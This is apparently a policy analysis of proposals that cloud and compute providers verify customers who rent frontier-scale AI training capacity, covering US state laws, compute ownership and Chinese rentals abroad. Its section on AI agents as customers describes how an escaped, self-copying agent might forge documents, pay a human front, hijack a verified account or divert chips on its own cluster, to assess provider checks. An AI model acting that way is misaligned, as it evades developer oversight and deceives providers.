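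Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. These fines are small for a company with billions in revenue, though the publicity might hurt more. A new state-backed research center at Binghamton University will independently evaluate advanced systems and help the state review developers' safety frameworks.

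Illinois has a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers notes that it adds independent audits of whether developers comply with their safety duties. For developers that take part, this weakens the argument that regulators must rely on the company's word. An auditor with access to the company should learn much more than a cloud provider can infer from chip-hours.

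The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations. In *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, Heim and colleagues counted only three or four models above that line in March 2024. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, including with fines. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model reaches the threshold or after learning that it will.

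The objection is mostly right for the best-known developers. Verifying the identity of a company that has already registered with New York and notified the Commission adds very little. A provider's records might still help a regulator check what the company has reported, but that is a reason to keep records about its compute rather than to verify its identity.

Registration, the safety framework and the quarterly summaries are required only of developers whose annual revenue, together with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The unknown company in the example has no revenue, so none of these requirements apply to it, even though it is spending $144 million on one training run. It must still provide a basic transparency report when it releases the model and report any critical incidents. National Law Review's summary of the law lists no duty to announce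 the training run beforehand.

The revenue limit sensibly spares small companies, but revenue is a poor measure of what a developer can build. A start-up can spend its investors' money on a frontier model years before it sells anything. If it keeps the model for internal use and no incident occurs, New York may never hear from it. A compute provider would see the order immediately, since its size depends on the model, not the company's sales.

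A legislature could close much of this gap without involving cloud firms by requiring all developers, whatever their revenue, to notify the government before any training run above 10^26 operations. The revoked Executive Order 14110 included a similar duty, and the EU already has its two-week rule. A company that trains in the US and never offers its model in Europe would generally have no reason to notify the Commission, but a federal law could cover it. A short notice would also cost a start-up much less than a full safety framework.

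With a notice rule like this in place, provider checks would mainly help the government find developers that should have notified it and didn't. Some would be hiding on purpose, and a company that breaks the law by staying silent may also lie to its provider, so verification would catch fewer of them than its supporters might hope. Others would be careless or mistaken. New York counts later fine-tuning towards the 10^26 operations, so a company could cross that threshold without noticing, and a foreign company might not realise that an American law applies to it. Provider checks should work rather well on these companies, because they have no reason to give a false name.

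It is hard to say how many such companies there will be. Sastry and colleagues put the number of organisations at the frontier in the tens. A company that hires researchers and raises hundreds of millions of dollars usually attracts attention, so it seems unlikely that many could remain completely unknown. It is easier to imagine a known company whose next training run nobody in government expects, perhaps because it has never built anything that large before.

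Heim and colleagues reply that they never meant provider duties to replace regulation of developers. They describe providers as a first line of detection and enforcement that supports rules for developers. This division of work seems right. The developer explains what it is building and how it tests it, while the provider can tell a government that a large customer exists and can cut that customer off if the law requires it.

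The reply also limits the case for provider checks. If they complement developer rules, their value depends on how good those rules are. They are more useful in a country that has no law on frontier developers, or one that exempts start-ups, than in a country where every large developer must give notice and submit to an audit. The checks also vary in independence, because some providers have close partnerships with the AI companies they serve, as Microsoft has had with OpenAI and Amazon with Anthropic, and some train frontier models themselves. A government may not learn much more about Google's models from Google's cloud business than from its AI researchers.

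Export control is the one purpose for which duties on developers are hardly an alternative to customer verification. The laws in New York and Illinois concern the safety of models, and a company that isn't allowed to use American chips has no incentive to tell the US government that it is renting them. The chip seller doesn't know who is renting the chips, so a government that wants to enforce the restriction needs information from the data center.

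## Do the leading AI developers rent their compute?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute, while Google, Meta and SpaceX run their AI laboratories mostly on chips they own. Customer checks by compute providers can therefore cover only some of the leading developers. Several of the rental deals signed in 2026 also resemble ownership so closely that it is hard to say who the provider is.

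### What the early proposals assumed

In 2023, Egan and Heim expected that cost would lead most developers to rent their compute. Training compute had grown 55-million-fold since 2010, and hardware had not become cheaper nearly as fast. They also wanted developers to keep renting, because most cloud providers were American and US rules could therefore reach their customers.

Heim and colleagues gave two further reasons in 2024. A large operator can supply chips with power, land, cooling and network connections more cheaply than a small one. Training a large model with the technology of the time also required all the chips to be in one place, so a developer couldn't use spare chips spread across many small data centers.

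These are good reasons to expect frontier training to happen in a small number of very large data centers, but weaker reasons to expect someone other than the developer to own them, since a company like Google has enough money and scale to build its own. Heim and colleagues recognised this, writing that the most advanced research was happening "at or with" the hyperscalers, the companies with the largest fleets of data centers. Their list of hyperscalers included Meta, Apple and ByteDance as well as the familiar cloud firms. The difference between "at" and "with" matters a lot for customer verification, because a laboratory inside a hyperscaler isn't its customer.

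### How concentrated the compute is

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to the research organisation Epoch AI. Epoch compares different chips by converting them to H100-equivalents, based on how many 8-bit operations each can perform per second. The data don't cover every chip, so the percentages are approximate.

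This looks like very good news for advocates of customer verification, because a government could cover most of the world's AI compute by writing rules for five American companies, all of which already have compliance departments.

The largest owners of AI compute do not rent all of it out. Meta owned about 10 percent of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* notes that it has no cloud division. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* estimates that Google held around 25 percent, and Google's finance chief has said that only about half of the company's machine-learning compute served Google Cloud in 2025. Subtracting Meta's share and half of Google's from the combined share of the five largest owners leaves about 49 percent of the total. That remainder still includes whatever Amazon and Microsoft used for their own products, so the five companies probably rented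 less than half of the world's AI compute to outside customers.

The largest individual sites fit better with the premise that leading AI developers rent their compute. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put New Carlisle in Indiana first, at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 near Memphis at 946 and Stargate Abilene in Texas at 824. San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. The ranking could easily be wrong, since about one in five of these estimates is off by more than a factor of 1.4.

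Epoch AI also lists who owns and uses each site. Amazon owns New Carlisle, which Anthropic uses, and Oracle owns Abilene, which OpenAI uses. SpaceX owns Colossus 2, which serves its own AI lab, SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), and Cursor, a coding company it bought in 2026. Anthropic also uses Colossus 2, so an outside developer uses at least part of each of the three largest sites. The main exception among the very large sites is Meta's Prometheus, which serves only Meta and had more computing power than any other site in late May 2026.

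A developer can cross the legal thresholds with a much smaller site, though. The 10^26-operation training run in the earlier example used 30,000 chips about as fast as an H100 for 100 days. New Carlisle had 690,000 H100-equivalents in March 2026, enough for 23 such runs at once. By that spring, SpaceX, CoreWeave, Fluidstack, Nscale and Alibaba, none of them among the five largest owners, each had at least one site with more than 30,000 H100-equivalents.

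A rule that covered only the five largest owners would therefore leave a developer several other places to train a model above the 10^26 threshold. Covering the smaller providers too shouldn't burden a regulator much yet, but unless governments raise the threshold, more companies will be able to host a run above it as data centers grow.

Newcomers also have plenty of capacity to rent. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the top frontier labs were not using most of the world's AI compute, although their share was growing.

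### Who owns the chips each developer uses

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates how much compute five leading developers had for research, training and inference. The table combines these estimates with what is known about the owners of that compute.

| Developer | Compute used, end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | Who owns the chips | Arrangement in 2026 | Is there an outside provider? |
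|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave | Rented from clouds, partly on campuses built for OpenAI | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 1.6 million | Google | In-house | Not for Google's own chips |
| Anthropic | 1.2 million | Mainly Amazon and Google, joined by SpaceX and others in 2026 | Rented from clouds, including whole sites | Yes |
| Meta | 1.0 million | Mainly Meta | Mostly owned, some rented | Only for the rented part |
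| SpaceXAI | 0.6 million | Mainly SpaceX | Mostly owned, while SpaceX rents capacity to others | Only for the rented part |
| Alibaba | Not established | Alibaba, at its Zhangbei site | Owned at that site | Not at that site |
| ByteDance, DeepSeek, Tencent | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Mistral | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |

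OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million of the five developers' 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 48 percent. Since Meta and SpaceXAI rented a little as well, roughly half of the five developers' compute came from an outside provider. Google DeepMind's figure is the least certain, because Google doesn't disclose how much of its compute goes to DeepMind. If only that figure varies across Epoch AI's range, OpenAI and Anthropic's combined share could be anywhere from 41 to 53 percent.

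**OpenAI** has roughly tripled its rented fleet each year, measured by electrical power, from 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 for research and training and half for inference. OpenAI may be starting to own data centers too. In November 2026 it made promises about "the campuses we own and operate", according to Shapero's *OpenAI rebrands data centers as ‘compute campuses,’ unveils new framework*. It isn't clear which campuses it meant, since Epoch AI lists Oracle, SoftBank or the Emirati company G42 as the owner of every OpenAI Stargate site it tracks.

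Anthropic is the clearest case of a frontier developer that rents. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) reports that the company spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and that by the end of June it had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Its compute and infrastructure costs over the same six months were $8.95 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* calculates that less than a third of this went on serving customers and most of the rest on training, research and internal use. So at least one leading developer trains its models on rented chips, as the premise requires.

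Anthropic rents from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, among others, and uses its own software to decide which work runs on whose chips. A government could therefore ask several companies about Anthropic's computing, but each knows only its own part of the total. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its cloud suppliers might learn about its business and compute needs and use the information to compete with it. This warning supports the claim that providers can see, at least in outline, what a large customer is doing.

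**Google** probably owns more AI compute than any other company. Epoch AI's median estimate is that it had about 5 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, that about 3.4 million of them were running, and that DeepMind used a little under half of those. Google has also agreed to rent 110,000 chips from SpaceX starting in October 2026, though it could presumably train a frontier model without renting any.

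**Meta** signed several cloud contracts in 2025, including one with CoreWeave for $14.2 billion and another with Google for $10 billion. Little of this capacity was available by the end of the year. Epoch AI's median guess is that Meta's AI laboratory was then renting about 91,000 H100-equivalents, or 9 percent of the compute it used, and Epoch gives a 25 percent chance that it was renting none. The share has probably risen since, because CoreWeave expected its contract to come into use during 2026.

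**SpaceXAI**, by contrast, has moved from renting compute toward owning it. In 2024, when it was called xAI, it trained Grok 2 on 20,000 H100s rented from Oracle. It opened its own data center, Colossus 1, that September, and by the end of 2025 it owned about 90 percent of the compute it used.

There is much less evidence about Mistral, the French developer, and the Chinese companies. Alibaba owns and uses a site at Zhangbei that had about 130,000 H100-equivalents in January 2026, so it could train a large model there without renting. Heim and colleagues counted ByteDance and Tencent as hyperscalers, which suggests they can also run large data centers but doesn't establish where they train their models. Epoch AI thinks most chips owned by Chinese companies are probably in China, and adds that these companies can also rent from clouds abroad.

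When a developer owns its chips, no independent company checks who is using them. This matters little for identifying a company as well known as Google, but more for stopping a training run. A government could order Microsoft to cut off OpenAI, but it would have to order Google to cut off its own laboratory. Whether the verification duty should cover in-house use is a separate question.

### When renting looks like owning

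Amazon built New Carlisle for Anthropic, and Epoch AI presumes that Anthropic is its only or main user. Anthropic is technically a cloud customer there, as is a student who rents one chip. But verification at a site like this is close to a formality, because Amazon didn't need a legal duty to find out who its customer was before it built one of the world's largest data centers.

Amazon could in principle refuse to serve Anthropic, but it would then have a huge campus without its main customer, and it is also an investor in Anthropic. Compute was scarce enough in 2026 that Amazon might find another tenant fairly quickly, but it would still have far more to lose than a provider that turns away one customer among thousands.

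Contracts can also slow a cut-off. SpaceX agreed in May 2026 to rent capacity to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, and either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to the SpaceX prospectus quoted by Willison (2026). If SpaceX gave notice on the first day of a 100-day training run, the run would be nearly finished when the notice expired. A government order could presumably work faster than a scheme that relied on the provider's normal right to end the contract.

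In some newer deals, it isn't obvious which company is the provider. OpenAI is leasing a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy, a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). That is about five times the total power OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. If SB Energy supplies the buildings and electricity while OpenAI brings in the chips, SB Energy is only a landlord and doesn't have the records of chip use that a cloud firm would.

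The building may also be sold. *Who Pays First* (Perera, 2026) describes a campus that SB Energy is developing for OpenAI in Ohio, where Nvidia has guaranteed part of what the landlord could lose and the terms let the landlord sell a building together with its lease. A government that wanted someone to carry out checks there would have to choose between the building's current owner, the chips' owner and the operator, who runs the machines day to day. The operator seems the most sensible choice, because only it can both measure and stop the use of the chips, but if the operator is OpenAI, the company would be checking itself.

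Anthropic has a similar plan called Anthropic Direct. Forlini describes it as essentially setting up its own data centers, although Anthropic will still lease them. Its partners will find the sites and power and manage the data centers, and Anthropic will pay them $125.2 billion in rent over five years. On that description, an outside operator could still check its customer. However, the operator may have no other customer at the site. Anthropic expects such deals to make up a growing share of its compute spending.

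A rental can also pass through more than one cloud company. Microsoft rents some of its compute from smaller cloud firms and rents it on to its own customers. Epoch AI is almost certain that Microsoft was the customer that accounted for 72 percent of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025. CoreWeave could verify Microsoft and still not know who was using the chips, so Microsoft would have to check the end users itself or identify them to CoreWeave.

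Google's cloud business rents chips to Anthropic and also runs Google's own Gemini models for business customers. If a law required checks only on outside customers, Google would have to keep records on Anthropic's use of its chips, but not on equally large jobs that its own lab, DeepMind, ran on the same kind of chips. Anthropic might reasonably consider that unfair, since the two companies compete.

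Companies also move between renting compute and supplying it. In May 2026 SpaceX rented all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips, and part of Colossus 2 to Anthropic, while still training its own Grok 5 model at Colossus 2. In less than two years the business had gone from renting Oracle's chips to being one of the largest providers, and Epoch AI thinks Meta may start selling capacity too. A law that applied to a fixed list of cloud companies would soon be out of date. It would be better to require any company that supplies a large amount of compute to another to verify its customers, so that a developer takes on the duty with its first big customer.

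SpaceX's customers also include Reflection AI, a start-up that builds AI models and pays $150 million a month. If Reflection pays the same price per unit of compute as Google pays SpaceX, it gets about 46,000 H100-equivalents, more than enough for a 10^26-operation training run. The proposals were meant to cover this kind of customer, a young company that can afford to rent a frontier-scale cluster but may not be able to build one. Customer verification might not cover such a company for long, though, because it could soon build its own cluster. xAI, founded in 2023, was running 100,000 chips of its own by September 2024.

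## Do the other actors of concern rent at that scale?

Besides the leading developers, the proposals mention Chinese companies and institutions that can't legally buy the best American chips, new developers that no government knows about, criminal and terrorist groups, and AI systems acting on their own. A check on large cloud customers can catch one of these actors only if the actor needs a very large amount of compute and rents it. There is good evidence of both for the biggest Chinese technology companies, and much less for the others.

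### Chinese universities and laboratories

The first well-documented cases were mostly small. In 2024 Reuters journalists read more than 50 tender documents posted in public Chinese databases over the previous year. They found at least 11 Chinese organisations that had sought restricted American technology or cloud services, according to VOA's *Chinese entities turn to Amazon cloud, rivals to access US chips, AI*. Four named Amazon Web Services (AWS) as the provider and went through Chinese intermediaries. This was legal at the time.

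Shenzhen University spent 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, on an AWS account with access to Nvidia's A100 and H100 chips. An intermediary, Yunda Technology, supplied the account, and the university's tender document of March 2024 gives no details of the project. Even at a cheap $2 per chip-hour, the money would have bought only 14,000 chip-hours. With only H100s, running at 40 percent of their peak speed, the university could have performed about 2 × 10^22 operations, or one five-thousandth of 10^26.

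*Closing the Remote Access Loop*, an article in Issues in Science and Technology by a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, uses this case to argue for mandatory customer verification. It notes that the case came to light only because journalists combed through procurement papers, which is a fair complaint about how little the government could see. But a scheme limited to frontier-scale customers would have exempted the university, and a provider that verified only its direct customer would have identified only Yunda Technology. Egan and Heim, however, suggest that providers investigate, "where relevant", anyone to whom a customer sublets its compute.

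A much larger request came in March 2024, when an institute of the University of Science and Technology of China issued a tender to rent 500 servers with eight A100s each, or 4,000 chips. An A100 is about a third as fast as an H100, so this rental would have exceeded the remote access rule's threshold of roughly 750 H100s. The institute would still have needed more than six years to perform 10^26 operations with those chips. A computing center in Hefei fulfilled the tender, but Reuters couldn't find out whose cloud it used. That May, the US government put the university on the Entity List, partly for its involvement in China's nuclear programme.

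### The large Chinese technology companies

By 2026 Chinese companies were renting on a much larger scale. Tencent has a deal with Oracle to lease 100,000 chips in Southeast Asian data centers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, which draws on Financial Times reporting. If those chips were only as fast as H100s, they could perform 10^26 operations in about a month. ByteDance and Alibaba were pursuing similar long-term leases.

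Moonshot, a Chinese AI laboratory, held talks about renting clusters in Europe with 8,000 or more Blackwell chips, the Nvidia generation that followed the H100 and H200. The talks came after the White House said that the company had gained access to Blackwell chips at a facility in Thailand. Moonshot wanted the European clusters for inference. A large lease doesn't show that the customer trained a model, though Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese groups' advanced work on overseas chips can include training.

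These companies rent because, unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, they can't lawfully buy the same chips. Chinese demand for AI chips far exceeds 5 million a year, while Chinese chip companies were likely to supply at most 3.5 million in 2026, and their chips aren't good enough to replace Nvidia's for every job. Nvidia has reportedly told its cloud partners verbally that at least 51 percent of their services must go to non-Chinese companies, though it hasn't confirmed this. A partner can't meet such a quota without finding out which of its customers are Chinese, so Nvidia may already be pushing providers towards a basic form of customer verification.

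Prices also give some evidence of how much Chinese companies were renting. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that the hourly price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell from $7.72 at the end of October 2026 to $7.19 shortly after Washington announced its new restrictions. The head of Liquid Compute, the start-up that tracks these prices, said Asian data centers that had counted on Tencent and other Chinese customers were trying to sell their spare capacity to Americans. But the price had already begun to fall in October, so the restrictions can't explain all the decline.

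### What is known about Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is the most detailed and most disputed case. Reuters reviewed internal records of 110 contract approvals from 2024 and 2025 worth a combined $13.3 billion, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026). The total includes loans, deposits and overlapping transactions, so it does not measure completed sales.

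Apex Enterprise Solutions, Alibaba's subsidiary in Singapore, appears repeatedly as a customer in the records. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) lists two refundable deposits from March 2025, one of $2.12 billion for 615 "computing modules" and one of $1.52 billion for 440 systems using Blackwell chips. Each deposit comes to about $3.45 million per unit, which is too much for an ordinary server, so each unit is probably a full rack of 72 chips. If so, the two deposits covered about 76,000 chips.

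Under another agreement, worth $1.1 billion, Megaspeed was to add 44,820 petaflops of capacity (a petaflop here is 10^15 operations per second) by the end of February 2026. Running at 40 percent of that capacity, Apex could have performed 10^26 operations in about 65 days. Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary ordered 249 modules with GB300 (Blackwell) chips in July 2025, and 44,820 petaflops is exactly 180 per module, so Apex was probably planning to rent those machines.

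Reuters couldn't establish which transactions the companies completed, who used all of the equipment or whether anyone obtained the US licences that some deals may have needed. But other evidence points to a large rental business. CNA's *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed over Nvidia scandal* reports that Apex had prepaid around $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing capacity in Southeast Asia, citing a person familiar with the matter. Corporate records in The Straits Times' *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via S’pore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* also show that Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged computer equipment to Apex in June 2024 as security for its obligations. It seems well established that an Alibaba company contracted to rent compute at frontier scale, but nobody has publicly established how much compute it received or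 what it used it for.

US authorities have separately been investigating since 2024 whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, and in November 2026 they confirmed that the investigation was criminal (Tom's Hardware, *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*). On 23 November the Commerce Department added Megaspeed, Apex and five related companies to the Entity List. It cited a "significant risk" of diversion but didn't claim that any had taken place (Bot Mutiny, *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce*, 2026).

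Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba calls the listing of Apex an error. Nvidia announced in December 2025 that its own review had found no evidence of diversion, according to UA.News' *US investigates Megaspeed over suspected Nvidia chip smuggling to China*. Bloomberg later traced a GB300 rack to a Shanghai data center linked to Megaspeed's former head, but nobody knows how the rack got there, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang*.

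If someone did smuggle chips to China, customer verification could not have stopped them, because the user in China would have had the hardware and needed no cloud provider. If Alibaba rented the chips abroad, Megaspeed would have learned almost nothing new from verification, because Apex's corporate records in Singapore list Alibaba Group as its ultimate parent and the two sides signed contracts worth billions. The US government had neither a clear rule against such rentals nor a way to see the provider's records. It also can't rely much on checks by a provider it suspects of breaking the law.

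### Unknown developers and the case of DeepSeek

Nobody has publicly identified a company that reached the frontier before outsiders knew it existed. The nearest example is probably DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory that grew out of a hedge fund. Its R1 model plainly surprised investors, since Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of market value on 27 January 2025, a week after the model's release.

DeepSeek had been working openly, though, publishing papers and releasing models since 2023. Its V2 model set off a price war among Chinese AI companies in May 2024. In December 2024 it published a technical report on V3, the model it built R1 on. It disclosed there that training V3 had taken about 2.8 million chip-hours on 2,048 H800s, a chip that Nvidia designed for the Chinese market.

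DeepSeek surprised people by building such a good model with so little compute. V3's size and the amount of data it was trained on imply about 3 × 10^24 operations, a thirtieth of the 10^26 threshold in New York's law. Egan and Heim warn that developers repeat and refine their work, so a project's total compute can be two to four times that of the training run. Even four times V3's compute would be about 1.3 × 10^25 operations, so a provider applying a 10^26 threshold would have had no reason to check DeepSeek.

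It is less clear how many chips DeepSeek had altogether and how it got them. In 2024 it described a cluster of about 10,000 A100s that it ran itself. It estimated the cost of training V3 at $5.6 million by assuming a rent of $2 per chip-hour, but that doesn't show that it rented any chips. If DeepSeek trained the model on its own machines in China, there was no cloud provider to verify DeepSeek as a customer.

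CNA reports that the US government had flagged DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies as national security risks, but held off adding them to its trade blacklist to avoid raising tensions with Beijing.

DeepSeek is only one company, and a developer that stayed hidden wouldn't appear in any list of examples. Some young companies, such as Reflection AI, do rent frontier-scale clusters, but Reflection is already known. The case for provider checks on new developers therefore rests mainly on what might happen in the future. DeepSeek weakens that case, because it showed that a good team can get surprisingly close to the leaders without a huge rented cluster.

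### Criminal and terrorist groups

Egan and Heim concede that their scheme would miss some dangerous models because these don't need much compute. They cite Urbina and colleagues, who in 2022 used a drug-discovery model to look for poisons instead. In under six hours on their company's own server, the model generated 40,000 molecules that it rated as suitably toxic.

A threshold low enough to cover work like this would burden the industry and produce more information than anyone could use. Egan and Heim would leave such risks to other safeguards, such as intelligence monitoring of particular groups and cooperation between government and industry against cyberattacks.

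A criminal group that wants a general-purpose model can also download one and run it on a few dozen chips. Renting 30 B300s for 30 days would cost about $155,000 at the November 2026 price of $7.19 per chip per hour. A successful ransomware gang could probably afford that, but 30 chips is a thousandth of the 30,000 in the earlier example of a frontier training run. Training a new model would cost vastly more and require researchers the gang would struggle to hire.

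Criminals rent computers, as did the foreign hackers whom President Trump's 2021 order targeted. This is a reason for a basic identity check on small accounts, but it isn't evidence that criminals rent at frontier scale. There appears to be no public case of a criminal or terrorist group training a frontier model on any chips, rented or not.

### AI agents as customers

An AI agent is a system that can carry out a series of actions on its own, such as writing software or opening an account. In a footnote on AI agents as customers, Egan and Heim imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm, a program that spreads by copying itself to other machines. They want providers to insist on a "legitimate legal entity", which in practice means a person or organisation that the law recognises and can hold responsible.

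An AI agent with some money and a copy of its own weights may be able to open an on-demand account with an email address and a payment card. If the provider also asks for proof of incorporation and the directors' government identification, the agent can't answer truthfully. It would have to forge the documents, pay a person to act as a front, or take over a verified customer's account. A shell company is also a legal entity, so the protection comes mainly from verifying the people behind it.

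The checks would also apply only if the agent were a large enough customer, and an agent that rented just enough chips to run a copy of itself would be far below any frontier threshold. However, Egan and Heim also suggest a tiered arrangement, with light identity checks on all cloud customers and thorough ones on those who reach the threshold. Only the light checks would be likely to catch an agent trying to copy itself.

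An agent seems unlikely to be able to rent at frontier scale, judging by the big rentals that came to light in 2026. Apex's contracts involved billions of dollars in deposits and security over the provider's equipment. Under one proposal, Moonshot would pay 30 to 50 percent more upfront than a non-Chinese customer. An agent would have to keep up a false identity through long negotiations with people who want to know whether they will be paid. But all the customers in these cases were companies, so the cases provide very little evidence about whether an agent could rent a handful of chips.

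An agent that escapes its developer's control may not need to rent compute. If it already runs on a large cluster, it could use some of those chips for its own purposes. The provider would see a verified customer using compute it had paid for.

### Which actor fits the premise best

Large Chinese technology companies are the most likely to rent at that scale, because they need a great deal of compute and export controls give them a strong reason to rent it abroad. Criminal and terrorist groups are the least likely, since they have little use for a frontier-scale cluster and can do most of what people fear with far fewer chips.

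The Chinese companies may not fit this pattern as well for much longer. Four people told Reuters that Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance were moving part of their 2027 budgets for Nvidia chips and computing services to domestic alternatives (AsiaOne, *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, 2026). They have plenty of data-center space for those chips. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) estimates that China has more than 24 gigawatts of data-center capacity, compared with 56 in the United States, and that the largest Chinese operator of AI and cloud services leases about a fifth of China's capacity.

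Power capacity is not the same as computing power, and China is short of good chips, so its companies will probably keep trying to rent chips abroad. But any work they move home will run on machines they own or rent from Chinese landlords and cloud providers, which have no reason to check customers for the US government.

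## Which customers should be verified

A law that makes compute providers verify their customers has to define "customer". Suppose a data center in Malaysia leases 2,000 chips to a reseller in Singapore. The reseller rents them to a British start-up, where an engineer opens the account. An investor in Dubai owns 40 percent of the start-up. The start-up is training a model for a German bank, whose staff will use it. Any of these people and companies could count as the customer.

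### Five possible customers

Checking the account holder's identity helps against hackers who sign up with invented names and stolen cards. It reveals little about a big training run, because the account holder is an engineer employed by the company doing the training, and a colleague could take over the account at any time.

The contracting company is the one that signs and pays. If a start-up rents from a reseller that rents from a data center, the data center's contracting company is the reseller, and the reseller's is the start-up. Providers need to check the contracting company before a large rental anyway, to see whether it can pay, but a front company with proper papers will pass this check.

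Egan and Heim use a FinCEN reporting rule's definition of a beneficial owner, which covers anyone who holds at least 25 percent of a company or exercises substantial control over it. This is a little broader than the rule for banks, which have to identify only one person who runs the company.

Both definitions cover only individuals, which is a serious gap for export control. For example, a publicly traded Chinese group might own all of a Singaporean subsidiary, with no shareholder owning 25 percent of the group. The subsidiary then has no beneficial owner by shareholding, and a provider may find only its managers, who could all be Singaporean. The remote access rule depends on where the ultimate parent company has its headquarters, so it covers this subsidiary. But a test based on parent companies can miss a Singaporean company owned by one person living in Shanghai, so a provider needs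 both tests to find both kinds of customer.

The reseller's client is the start-up, which the data center can identify only through the reseller. The end users of the trained model are the bank's staff, and most proposals leave them out. Heim and colleagues don't count a service that only offers ready-made models as a compute provider. The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal similarly covered products on which a customer can run software "that is not predefined", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Commerce Department Proposes Cybersecurity/AI Reporting and "KYC" Requirements for Certain Cloud Providers* (2024). Asking a chatbot questions doesn't make someone a compute customer under either definition.

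For early warning about dangerous models, the start-up is the most useful party to identify, because it decides what to train. For export control, a government also cares who owns the start-up and who gets the model.

### What a provider would ask, and what it would have to judge

Egan and Heim list the information that a provider might collect about a large customer and the signs that the customer is "high-risk". Two careful providers would record some of these items in the same way, but other items depend on the judgment of whoever is checking.

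| Information or indicator | Fact or judgement | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Company name, legal form, incorporation papers, registered office, tax number, articles of association | Fact, usually in a register | A shell company has all of these |
| Directors, senior managers and board members | Fact | They may be stand-ins |
| Each owner's name, aliases, date and place of birth, nationality, home address and identity number | Fact, but the customer chooses whom to name | The customer may leave an owner out |
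| Purpose of the compute, and anyone the customer sublets it to | The customer's own statement | Hard to confirm |
| Presence on the US sanctions list or the Entity List | Fact | A new company won't be on a list yet |
| Home country on FATF's high-risk list | Fact | FATF made the list for money laundering |
| Owners or board members with "significant ties" to a country of concern | Judgement | Providers will disagree about "significant" |
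| Directors affiliated with research institutions from such a country | Mostly fact | Includes many ordinary academics |
| Internet addresses in such a country, or large data flows to or from it | Measurement, but "large" is a judgement | Customers can disguise their location |
| Unclear source of funding | Judgement | Private investors often want secrecy |
| A request for far more compute than cutting-edge models typically use | Measurement, then judgement | Includes well-known leading developers |

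Factual indicators are easier to check but don't always match the risk. In August 2023 FATF's high-risk list consisted of North Korea, Iran and Myanmar. An indicator based on that list wouldn't flag customers from China, the main target of American chip controls.

Providers' judgements about a customer's foreign ties could do more harm. Suppose a start-up's board includes a chemist with a part-time post at a university in Shanghai. One provider might accept the start-up without concern, while another might report it or turn it away to avoid trouble. A government-written profile would help only if it were specific. "A director holds a paid post at an organisation on the Entity List" is a better test than "significant ties". It would miss some people, but providers would apply it consistently, and honest customers could find out in advance whether they met it.

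The indicator for unusually large requests should be treated differently from the others, because matching it isn't evidence that a customer has done anything wrong. OpenAI or Anthropic might match it each time they trained a much bigger model. The indicator is still useful for alerting a government that something new is coming.

The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal had a shorter list of customer details, aimed at hackers. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, it included the customer's address, means and source of payment, email addresses, telephone numbers and the IP addresses used to access the account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) records that commenters, including companies, told the department that providers had no standard set of questions, though most asked for an email address and a payment method.

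### Foreign customers only, or domestic ones too

Verifying only foreign customers has a legal advantage in the United States. The two presidential orders behind the 2024 proposal relied partly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, a law for dealing with threats from abroad. A duty to check Americans would probably need a different legal basis. A foreign-only rule could also spare domestic customers the paperwork and loss of privacy.

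A rule aimed at foreign customers is hard to apply without also burdening American ones. The 2024 US proposal required "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claimed to be American, and Steptoe, a law firm, concluded that providers might have to apply most or all of their verification programme to every account holder. Crowell & Moring, another law firm, added that a foreign beneficial owner was enough to require verification. An American start-up with a Canadian founder would therefore have gone through the same process as a Canadian company.

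Many commenters supported verifying all prospective customers. Others thought verification would fail because skilled hackers know how to avoid identity checks.

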